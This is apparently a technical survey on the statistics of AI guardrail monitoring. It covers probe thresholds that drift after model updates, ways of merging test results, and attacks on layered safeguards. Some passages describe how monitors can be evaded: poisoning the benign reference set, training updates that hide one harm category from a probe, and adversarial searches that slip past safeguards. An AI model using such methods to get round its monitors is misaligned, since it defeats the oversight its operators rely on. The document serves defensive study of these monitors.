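A threshold set from calibration scores is valid only for the model that produced those scores. After an update, the guardrail scores new prompts using the new model's activations, so the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If an update raises the mean by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean,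 and the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4 percent. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, the threshold is only 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the rate reaches 6.4 percent.

This failure can leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and an update adds 0.5 to every score, harmful or benign. Each harmful prompt still outscores the same benign prompts as before, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But at the old threshold, false alarms rise from 1 to 3.4 percent and detection rises from 75 to 88 percent. If the update subtracts 0.5 instead, false alarms fall to 0.2 percent and detection to 57 percent, again with no change in AUROC.

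*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows the same effect in artificial data. Adding a constant to all scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5 to 55 percent. Setting a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to a large shift of this kind, but only 17 to 37 percent of the accuracy lost when the signal itself had weakened.

Researchers have mostly used AUROC to judge whether old probes work on updated models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update on two open models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of cases after quantization, and in 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Retraining the probe recovered nearly all of the loss, so the updated models still represented the property the probe detects, but in a different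 direction. Duan didn't measure false alarms at the old threshold, so the quantization result applies only to how well the probes rank prompts.

After a model update, a probe can keep nearly the same AUROC but raise more false alarms at the same threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors, including reasoning models trained on another model's output. AUROC fell by at most 0.015, and Tsatsos concluded that the probes could be reused. But on the reasoning models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 38 to 68 percent of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 29 to 42 percent on the base models. Tsatsos advises recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset.

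### Sixteen public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's public successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. They say that a guardrail "fails closed" if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more.

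False alarms rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger change. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become stale.

| Update | False-alarm rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
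| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, both chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why Mistral's is 17.4 and not 15.)

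In the last row, the guardrail failed open and caught half as many harmful prompts as before. This type of failure is more dangerous. It is also harder to notice, because users complain when a chatbot refuses harmless requests, but few will report that it has become more permissive.

In the study's first phase, where a base model was turned into a chatbot, eight of nine cases failed closed. In the second, where an existing chatbot was updated, two of nine failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within the limits. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that the first kind of change does more damage, because the phases also differed in how the probe read the prompts. In the first phase, both models received the bare prompt. In the second, the chat models received it in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged activations only over the user's words. When Shire and Kim repeated the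 second phase with probes that read the last position of the formatted prompt, no case failed closed and three failed open, so even the direction of the failure can depend on where the probe reads.

The count of eight is also uncertain, because Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing the first results, and in three of the eight cases the range of ratios across random splits includes 2. The largest changes are well outside the variation across splits. Different hardware can't explain them either, since running one unchanged model on two types of chip changed the false-alarm rate by less than 1 percent of its value.

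The target false-alarm rate also matters. With thresholds set at 5 percent, only five of the 18 cases failed closed. This fits a normal distribution, where a rise in the mean causes a larger relative increase in false alarms when the threshold is stricter. A rise of 0.5 standard deviations multiplies a 5 percent false-alarm rate by 2.5, a 1 percent rate by 3.4 and a 0.1 percent rate by 4.8.

The type of training may also matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm, though they trained only one model on each dataset.

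### Two numbers that explain most of the change

The example with the bell curve used only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model tests whether these are enough to explain real updates. It takes each benign score s from before the update and replaces it with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. It then counts how many of the adjusted scores reach the old threshold.

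In the second phase, Shire and Kim predicted how accurately the model would estimate changes in the false-alarm rate, and recorded these predictions before any of the test scores existed. The estimated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5 percent of 63 cases, which included probes at other layers. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed, the model was this accurate 77 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a version that adjusted only the mean. An operator who corrects only for a shift in the average score would therefore often set the wrong threshold.

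The two-moment model needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change only after the update. But an operator can get those scores before release by running stored benign prompts through the new model.

### Choosing what to test

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cases from the first phase, with probes at many layers. On average, about 103 of the cases were damaged, meaning that the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

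The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC falls by 0.05 or drops below 0.70. The estimated-rate check needs no new labels. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the stored benign prompts' scores on each model, assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and estimates the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. In the example above, it would estimate a rise from 1 to 6.4 percent. The check raises an alarm if the estimate has at least doubled or halved. An operator can also count the stored prompts that reach the threshold. The last check is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the old and new scores.

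| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised alarms in nearly half of the undamaged cases. It correctly detected that the scores had changed, but the change had little effect on the guardrail's false-alarm rate. With 1,000 scores from each model, the test rejects at the 5 percent level when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.06. A rise of 0.2 in the mean creates a gap of 0.08, which is enough to reject, but it raises the false-alarm rate only from 1 to 1.7 percent.

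The test can also miss an update that raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose an update moves 2 percent of benign prompts from the middle of the distribution to just above the threshold. The false-alarm rate triples, but the largest gap between the old and new score distributions is only 0.02, which the test will usually miss. The estimated-rate check could miss the change too, because the scores no longer follow a bell curve. A direct count would find about 30 flagged prompts in 1,000 instead of 10.

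A general test of shift checks whether the scores have changed, and after an update they nearly always have. The operator needs to know whether the guardrail's false-alarm rate is still acceptable, and can make that the null hypothesis. Suppose the operator will tolerate a rate of up to 2 percent and has 1,000 benign prompts that were not used to set the threshold. If the guardrail's true rate is within that limit, a test that rejects when the updated guardrail flags 29 or more prompts will wrongly reject less than 5 percent of the time. If the true rate has risen to 4 percent, the test will detect this about 97 percent of the time.

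The comparison favours the estimated-rate check because that check uses the same factor of two that defines damage. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a higher cutoff would flag fewer undamaged cases, but the operator would have no obvious way to choose the cutoff, because the same gap between distributions can correspond to very different false-alarm rates.

### Re-setting the threshold

Once a check has found a problem, the simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 percent of them. In the example with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.29. This repeats conformal calibration on the new model, and it works as long as the stored prompts still resemble benign traffic. Adapting to a model update is easier than adapting to a change in the prompts, because the operator can rescore the same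 prompts instead of reweighting old examples, which can fail without warning.

In all nine first-phase cases, the new threshold brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. These averages cover many random splits, and a single re-set is less precise. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign examples needed,

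n ≈ 4 / (r²p),

where p is the target rate and r is the relative error the operator will accept. For a 1 percent target, an error of up to half the target requires 1,600 examples, and an error of up to a tenth requires 40,000. Berlin's own method recalibrates the whole range of scores at each release, so that a score of 0.5, for instance, always corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Teams that use different thresholds to block, alert or escalate can then keep them when the model changes.

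If the users have changed along with the model, the operator also needs fresh benign prompts. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* that a small new sample controls the false-alarm rate only loosely, and they propose a way to also use the old data when they are informative.

Setting a new threshold doesn't restore the detection rate. After Mistral's update, the old threshold caught 79 percent of harmful prompts but had a 15 percent false-alarm rate. The new one caught 35 percent, slightly below the 40 percent caught before the update. To catch more without raising the new threshold's false-alarm rate, the operator would need a better probe.

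Some methods try to preserve the probe itself. Duan mapped the updated model's activations back towards the old ones, which restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried this in 27 cases. The false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe activations relative to a set of anchors. Probes built this way kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did, but Bakker and Louizos caution that transfer to another model can still fail. With either method, the operator still has to measure the false-alarm rate.

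### When the reference data are wrong

The threshold can be re-set from live traffic, without stored prompts. One method finds what share of traffic reached the old threshold and picks a new threshold that the same share reaches on the updated model. This works only if the proportion of harmful prompts stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that proportion from 1 to 5 percent, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and detection fell to between 21 and 32 percent.

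A stored set of benign prompts avoids this problem but must be free of harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1 percent false-alarm target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, through mislabelling or tampering, they can become the ten highest and push the threshold above the score of every benign prompt. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a guardrail with this much contamination caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. The false-alarm rate also fell almost to zero, so anyone who tracked only complaints would mistake the failure for an improvement.

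A contaminated reference set also weakened the MMD test for model extraction, but it did so by shifting the average. Here a few extreme items are enough to cause damage, which makes the contamination easier to find. The operator can restrict who may edit the set and have someone read the highest-scoring prompts before each recalibration.

Even a clean set of benign prompts can't show whether the probe still detects harm. Shire and Kim trained updates meant to lower the probe's scores for a single category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, three of five updates sharply reduced detection without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing the probe on a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss each time. However, they added this check after seeing the attack's results and didn't test it against an attacker who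 knew about it.

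## How can several tests be combined under one error rate?

Suppose an operator runs three prompt filters, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. The combined false-alarm rate depends on how much their errors overlap. It is 1 percent if the filters all flag the same harmless prompts and 3 percent if their false alarms never overlap. The combined miss rate is even less certain. Under the limits that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies to such combinations, two filters that each miss 40 percent of attacks could together miss anywhere from none to 40 percent.

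The upper limit of 3 percent assumes that the filters behave the same together as they do alone. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They set the thresholds of four safeguards to block 1 percent of a collection of general instructions. The other three were a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote.

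They then tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Each safeguard alone left between 8 and 39 percent of these prompts unanswered, and 60 percent went unanswered with at least one of the seven. All seven together left 83 percent unanswered. These rates were high partly because the prompts looked more suspicious than the general instructions used for calibration. The safeguards also affected one another, since 23 of the prompts got an answer with every safeguard alone but none with all seven together. For example, the aggregator was now voting on replies from a model that the system prompt had made more likely to refuse.

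### Merging p-values

When several tests have the same null hypothesis, such as "this request is ordinary", the operator can combine their p-values into one and compare it with a single significance level. For example, three tests with p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 would give one combined p-value.

The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.06. It relies on the union bound, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K tests, the chance that at least one p-value is at or below α/K is therefore at most K × α/K = α, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

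Fisher's method uses all three p-values. It multiplies them to get a product q, and if the tests are independent, −2 ln q follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. For three tests, this makes the merged p-value

p = q (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln q.

Here q is 0.00024 and L is about 8.3, so p is about 0.011. At the 5 percent level, the operator would reject with Fisher's method but not with Bonferroni's. However, Fisher's method counts the same evidence several times if the tests overlap. If all three were copies of one test, a combined test at the 5 percent level would reject whenever the shared p-value fell below about 0.12, so its false-alarm rate would be about 12 percent.

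The average of several p-values is not necessarily a valid p-value. Suppose the first p-value, p₁, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Let the second be 0.10 − p₁ when p₁ is below 0.10, and equal to p₁ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is 0.05 whenever p₁ is below 0.10, which happens 10 percent of the time, twice the 5 percent allowed for a valid p-value. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) recounts that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value and that no smaller factor does in general. It also works out the factors for other kinds of average.

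| Rule | Calculation for three tests | Merged p-value | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3 × smallest | 0.06 | None |
| Fisher | Formula above | 0.011 | Independent tests |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 × mean | 0.24 | None |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 × mean | 0.17 | None |
| Harmonic mean | 2.75 × mean | 0.11 | None |

Bonferroni does well when one test gives strong evidence and the rest give little, but averaging the p-values does better when many tests agree. If twenty tests all gave a p-value of 0.02, Bonferroni would return 0.40 and twice the mean would return 0.04.

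The correction factors protect against forms of dependence that may not be present. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the mean of identical p-values is that same p-value, so copies of one test would need no factor. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence but still helps. If the p-values are exchangeable, as when one test is repeated on random subsamples of the same data, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) allows twice the smallest running mean as the merged p-value. For p-values arriving in the order 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, the running means are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12, so the merged value is 0.04. Three different tests are not exchangeable in this sense, so this rule wouldn't apply to them.

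Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, merged p-values to detect questions outside a specialised model's field. They switched off more and more neurons in one layer until the model's answer changed, expecting answers to unfamiliar questions to change sooner. To get a conformal p-value, they compared how many neurons this took with how many it took for calibration questions. They did this at layers 7, 15 and 22 and merged the three p-values, which are dependent because they come from the same question.

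On two medical models, the merged test had a higher AUROC than every baseline, though layer 7 alone did about as well in some comparisons. For EYE-LLaMA, an eye-medicine model, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit at every level tested, up to 50 percent. For MentaLLaMA, a mental-health model, it exceeded the limit at the higher levels. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the calibration data, and merging p-values does not correct them if they were already invalid.

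One of their four rules is also too lenient. They multiply the harmonic mean by ln K, which Vovk and Wang give only as an approximation for very large K. With three tests, ln K is 1.10, but the correct factor is 2.75. In the example above, using ln K would give a merged p-value of 0.042 instead of 0.11, and in the worst case the false-alarm rate would be 2.5 times its nominal level.

An operator with enough benign data can avoid choosing a factor by using Fisher's product, or any other combination, as a score. The operator runs 999 ordinary calibration requests through the same tests and ranks a new request's score among theirs. The resulting conformal p-value is valid for any dependence between the tests, because the calibration requests have the same dependence.

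### Merging e-values

E-values, which have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, are easier to merge. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if the tests share all their data. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that no other rule can give stronger evidence against the null if it treats the tests alike and is valid under any dependence between them.

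Suppose three tests give e-values of 30, 2 and 0.5. Their average is 10.8, below the threshold of 20 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so the merged test does not reject. The first test would have rejected on its own, but the operator can't pick it after seeing the results. The operator can use a weighted average if they fix the weights in advance. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have given a merged e-value of about 24, which is above the threshold.

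The product of the three e-values is 30, which is enough to reject. Multiplying is valid if the tests are independent or, more generally, if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. A betting monitor meets this condition when each bet is fair given everything before it. Two tests on the same data usually don't meet it. Suppose an e-value is 30 with probability 1/30 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but if a second test is a copy of the first, the product is 900 with probability 1/30 and has an expected value of 30.

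A single e-value of 0 also makes the whole product 0, however strong the other evidence is. Vovk and Wang describe rules in between, such as averaging the products of all pairs. Here the pairs give 60, 15 and 1, which average about 25. This rule needs the same assumption as the full product but tolerates one uninformative test.

If some tests produce p-values and others e-values, the operator has to convert one kind into the other. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 becomes a p-value of 0.05. Converting p-values to e-values loses more evidence. The formula 1/(2√p) turns a p-value of 0.02 into an e-value of only 3.5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

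### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A merged test checks whether anything is wrong, but a security team that investigates a stream of suspicious account groups has a separate null hypothesis for each group. The team may accept some false alarms as long as most of its investigations find something. The relevant error rate is then the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms.

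Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, show how to control this rate when the tests arrive one at a time and the team must decide on each immediately. Their method, e-LOND, gives test t the level

αₜ = α γₜ (Nₜ₋₁ + 1),

where α is the target, Nₜ₋₁ is the number of alarms so far, and the numbers γₜ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. It raises an alarm if the e-value eₜ is at least 1/αₜ. Each earlier alarm makes the next test more lenient, because one more false alarm matters less among many.

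To prove the bound, let N be the final number of alarms. A false alarm at test t adds 1/N to the false share. Since N is at least Nₜ₋₁ + 1 and αₜeₜ is at least 1, that addition is at most αₜeₜ/(Nₜ₋₁ + 1), which equals αγₜeₜ. The expected value of eₜ is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, so test t adds at most αγₜ on average. Summing over all tests gives at most α. Because the number of earlier alarms cancels out, the bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

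The older LOND method uses the same levels with p-values, but its guarantee holds only if they are independent or positively dependent in a specific sense. To allow for any dependence, its successor r-LOND divides the level for test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 5.2 at the hundredth test. An operator who compares each day's traffic with one fixed reference sample could benefit from e-LOND, because an unlucky sample distorts all the later tests together, which makes them dependent.

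However, the levels shrink over time. With a target of 10 percent and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the tenth test needs an e-value of 1,100 if there have been no alarms, or 220 if there have been four. The hundredth test needs 101,000 if there have been no alarms.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, try to recover some of this lost power by giving each test a share of the remaining budget. Their method, e-LORD, raises the share after a test without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm. It requires each e-value to be valid given the earlier decisions, which is stricter than e-LOND's condition. Older p-value methods regain some budget after every alarm. e-LORD does not, because when tests are dependent, one false alarm can make the next more likely. Its budget can therefore still run out. If the share stayed at 1 percent, 37 percent of the budget would remain after 100 tests and almost nothing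 after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues propose variants for long streams.

A false-discovery guarantee is a poor fit for some monitors. If no attack happens, every alarm is false, so a target of 10 percent allows at most a 10 percent chance of any alarm. If there are many obvious attacks, the same target becomes lenient. For example, 90 correct alarms about crude spam allow about ten false accusations against customers. An operator who considers those accusations more serious should control their error rate separately.

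### Fusing scores into one likelihood ratio

The merging rules above use only how unusual each result would be under the null hypothesis. If the operator also knows how attacks behave, the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best possible combination is a likelihood ratio computed from the joint probabilities of all the scores.

Ray proves that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can achieve a better trade-off between false blocks and misses. Adding information can't worsen the best achievable trade-off, since a tester can always ignore an extra score. But an extra score may not improve it, even if it is related to the others.

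In an invented example, filters A and B each flag 5 percent of harmless prompts. A flags 60 percent of attacks and B flags 50 percent. Most of their false alarms are on the same prompts, such as crime fiction.

| Result | Share of harmless prompts | Share of attacks | True ratio | Ratio assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 4% | 30% | 7.5 | 120 |
| Only A flags | 1% | 30% | 30 | 6.3 |
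| Only B flags | 1% | 20% | 20 | 4.2 |
| Neither flags | 94% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the false-alarm rate can be at most 2 percent, the best test blocks a prompt when exactly one filter flags it, which catches half of the attacks. If the limit is 5 percent, the best test also blocks three quarters of the prompts that both filters flag, and it catches 72.5 percent of attacks. Filter A alone catches 60 percent at the same 5 percent false-alarm rate.

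An operator who multiplied the two filters' separate ratios would do much worse. A flag from both filters would look like the strongest evidence of an attack, when it is weaker evidence than a flag from only one. The operator would block prompts flagged by both filters first, expecting a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent but getting 4 percent. Recalibrating the combined score on harmless prompts would correct the false-alarm rate, but those prompts would still wrongly rank above prompts flagged by only one filter.

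Ray's result therefore applies to the true ratio, which operators have to estimate. Ten filters with yes-or-no outputs have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and most will be rare or absent in any collection of known attacks. A fitted model can pick up chance patterns in the training data, so adding a score can make the estimated combination worse even though it can't worsen the ideal one.

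The result also assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what happens next, which is often false for AI agents. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a 7-billion-parameter model to judge each action. The gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Some of these 22 may reflect variation between runs, but an agent can also respond to a blocked action by trying a different harmful one. Scores collected without the gate don't show how often this happens.

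### Do layered safeguards fail on different inputs?

People often justify layers of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If attacks get past one safeguard with probability p₁ and past another with probability p₂, the probability that the same prompt gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If each safeguard lets through 30 percent of attacks, two of them together let through 9 percent when ρ is 0 and about 22 percent when ρ is 0.6.

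Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this correlation for their seven safeguards. They attacked each one separately with a search that combined fluent sentences until the model began to comply with a harmful request. For pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this was because some harmful requests are easier to elicit than others, not because the safeguards share weaknesses. Adjusting for the difference between requests removed 71 percent of the correlation, and repeated runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The study found no pair of safeguards that clearly failed together more often than two runs on the unprotected model succeeded together.

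That comparison used different prompts for each safeguard, because the attacker adapted to each one. In deployment, every safeguard receives the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran each safeguard on all 800 prompts from the searches. The guard model blocked 786. A filter for improbable text and a probe on an early layer blocked none. Their failures were therefore perfectly correlated, but because neither blocked anything, the correlation is no evidence about whether they share weaknesses.

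The last comparison attacked the assembled stack directly.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best safeguard other than the guard model | 65% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% |
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47 percent for the six safeguards by counting the requests that succeeded against all six when each was attacked separately. Randomness in the attack may explain part of the gap, because a request counted only if six separate searches all succeeded, and any search can fail by chance.

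The six extra safeguards thus lowered the success rate from 3.0 to 2.3 percent, a difference that chance could explain, while refusals of the harmless counterparts rose from 26 to 83 percent. A guard model is not always enough, however, since 19 percent of attack prompts got past it when another language model rewrote them. The study covers two older models with 7 billion parameters, and on the better-protected one, attacks succeeded too rarely to compare the correlations.

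### A union bound without enough data

The union bound holds however the tests depend on one another, but each test must have the false-alarm rate assigned to it. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when that rate is uncertain. The study monitored Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for damage during further training. It tracked five statistics of the model's activations, each with one CUSUM chart to detect a rise and another to detect a fall, which made ten tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during a run below 5 percent meant limiting each test's chance to at most 0.5 percent.

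Wang set the monitor's thresholds using two of three healthy training runs and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each run was the test run once. The monitor raised a false alarm all three times, after 60, 460 and 450 of 600 steps. With two calibration runs, a test's observed false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so two runs can't establish a rate of 0.5 percent. A simulation combined twelve independent statistics whose thresholds gave no false alarms on two calibration series. The combined monitor raised a false alarm on 98.5 percent of new series.

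The monitor detected all nine damaged runs within 60 steps. But a simpler check, measuring how well the model predicted a fixed set of held-out text, was at least as fast in eight of the nine and gave no false alarms on the healthy runs.

Certifying a rate of 0.5 percent for each test by ranking would take at least 199 healthy runs. Combining the ten tests before calibrating would take fewer runs. If the operator fixes the scale of each statistic in advance and records only the largest of the ten in each run, 19 healthy runs are enough for a test at the 5 percent level, however many statistics there are.

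### Dividing a budget between stages

The union bound is loose when false alarms overlap, but in some systems they cannot overlap. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade of three language models. The cheapest model answers first, and the system returns its answer if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the question goes to the next model. The system can accept an answer to each question at only one stage, so the risks of accepting a wrong answer at each stage add up exactly to the risk for the whole system.

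To combine several stages under one error rate, each stage's errors must be counted as a share of all questions. Suppose a stage accepts answers to 10 of 100 questions and two of those answers are wrong. Its error rate among the answers it accepts is 20 percent, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk.

Sun and colleagues divide a total risk budget between the stages of a cascade, choose the confidence thresholds on one set of data, and then check each stage on new data. A stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its budget, where n is the number of questions in the check and m is the number of wrong answers the system accepts at that stage. The system uses the cascade only if every stage passes and otherwise switches to a fallback. This limits the expected risk even when the stages' errors are correlated.

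The reported results use a total budget of 45 percent, which is very lenient. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the cascade accepted wrong answers to 16.7 percent of questions, compared with 18.0 percent for a method that checked only the total. This is a difference of four answers out of 300 test questions. The risk also excludes wrong answers from the fallback, so a system that always used the fallback would meet any budget. The clearer benefit of checking each stage is that a failed check shows which stage exceeded its share of the budget.

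The same accounting works for a series of prompt filters. If each harmless prompt counts against the first filter that blocks it, the filters' contributions add up exactly to the system's false-alarm rate.

Combining tests across the steps of a task is harder, because several steps can fail. Ray divides the allowed risk by the number of steps, so an agent with ten actions and a 5 percent limit on missed violations gets a limit of 0.5 percent per action. Conformal calibration at that level needs at least 199 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but small samples remain a problem. In a test of single decisions, Ray had 35 violations and used about half of them for calibration. With a 5 percent limit, the procedure resulted in blocking everything for all 23 judges he tried, because 18 examples, even with no misses, cannot certify a miss rate below 1/19, or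 about 5.3 percent.

### An error budget for three tests

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day. A prompt test examines each one. Every night, a model-change test compares the model's answers to a fixed set of questions with its earlier answers, and every week, an output test scores a sample of replies. If the operator sets every test's level at 1 percent, the tests can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

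| Test | Frequency | Result of a 1% level, if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt test | Every prompt | 1,000 harmless prompts blocked a day |
| Model-change test | Nightly | 97% chance of a false alarm within a year |
| Output test | Weekly | 41% chance of a false alarm within a year |

(The last two figures assume that the results are independent from one run to the next.)

A single limit on the chance of any false alarm can't cover mistakenly blocked prompts. To keep the chance of blocking even one of the year's 36.5 million harmless prompts below 1 percent, the union bound would require testing each prompt at a level of about 1 in 3.65 billion. Conformal calibration at that level would need billions of harmless examples.

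The operator therefore needs two budgets. Wrongly blocking a prompt does little damage, so the budget for these errors can be a rate, such as 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, or 100 a day. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 harmless examples to set a 0.1 percent limit, and preferably many more. If several filters can block a prompt, the limit should apply to their combined decision, which the operator can calibrate as a single score.

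An alarm that takes the whole service offline is much more disruptive. Suppose the operator allows a 5 percent chance of ever shutting the service down by mistake. The prompt test can contribute to this decision too, through a betting monitor that checks whether the share of flagged prompts has risen above a tolerated limit. The operator splits the 5 percent by giving 1 percent to this monitor and 2 percent each to the model-change and output tests.

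| Monitor | Budget | Wealth needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged prompts | 1% | 100 |
| Model change | 2% | 50 |
| Output quality | 2% | 50 |

By the union bound, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, even if the monitors are dependent. This holds however often each monitor runs, because the limit on wealth applies over the monitor's whole lifetime. With ordinary p-values, the nightly test would need a level of 0.02/365 for a one-year guarantee, and a permutation test would need at least 18,249 random splits to reach that level.

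Dividing the error budget among tests raises the wealth each test must reach, but the number of requests needed grows more slowly than that threshold because evidence multiplies. In the earlier example, where a guardrail's flag rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, reaching a wealth of 20 took about 380 requests, and reaching 100 takes about 580.

The operator can do slightly better by averaging the three wealths with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20. This happens whenever one monitor reaches its own threshold, but it can also happen when several monitors have moderate evidence. For example, wealths of 30, 20 and 18 give a weighted average of about 21, although none of the three would have raised an alarm alone. Averaging requires each monitor's bets to stay fair given everything the other monitors have observed, which separate thresholds don't require.

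Each planned update also uses part of the budget, because the operator has to restart the model-change test with a new baseline, and every restart is another chance of a false alarm. With four planned updates, the test runs five times. Splitting its 2 percent evenly gives each run 0.4 percent, which raises the threshold from 50 to 250.

The operator can check the rate of blocked prompts within days by reviewing a random sample of them and estimating how many were harmless. The 5 percent limit on false shutdowns in a year of operation is much harder to check, because confirming it directly with 95 percent confidence would take at least 59 independent years in which nothing was wrong and no alarm sounded. Replaying ordinary traffic can reveal a false shutdown rate far above the limit, but confidence in the exact figure has to come from the assumptions behind each test.

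## What does one framework offer over separate filters?

An operator can protect a chatbot with separate filters, each with its own data, threshold and alarm. One might detect jailbreaks, another leaked card numbers and a third toxic replies. A unified framework can run many of the same checks, but as tests on parts of one system: the prompts, the model's responses and the checker that scores the result. The tests share stored data and an error budget.

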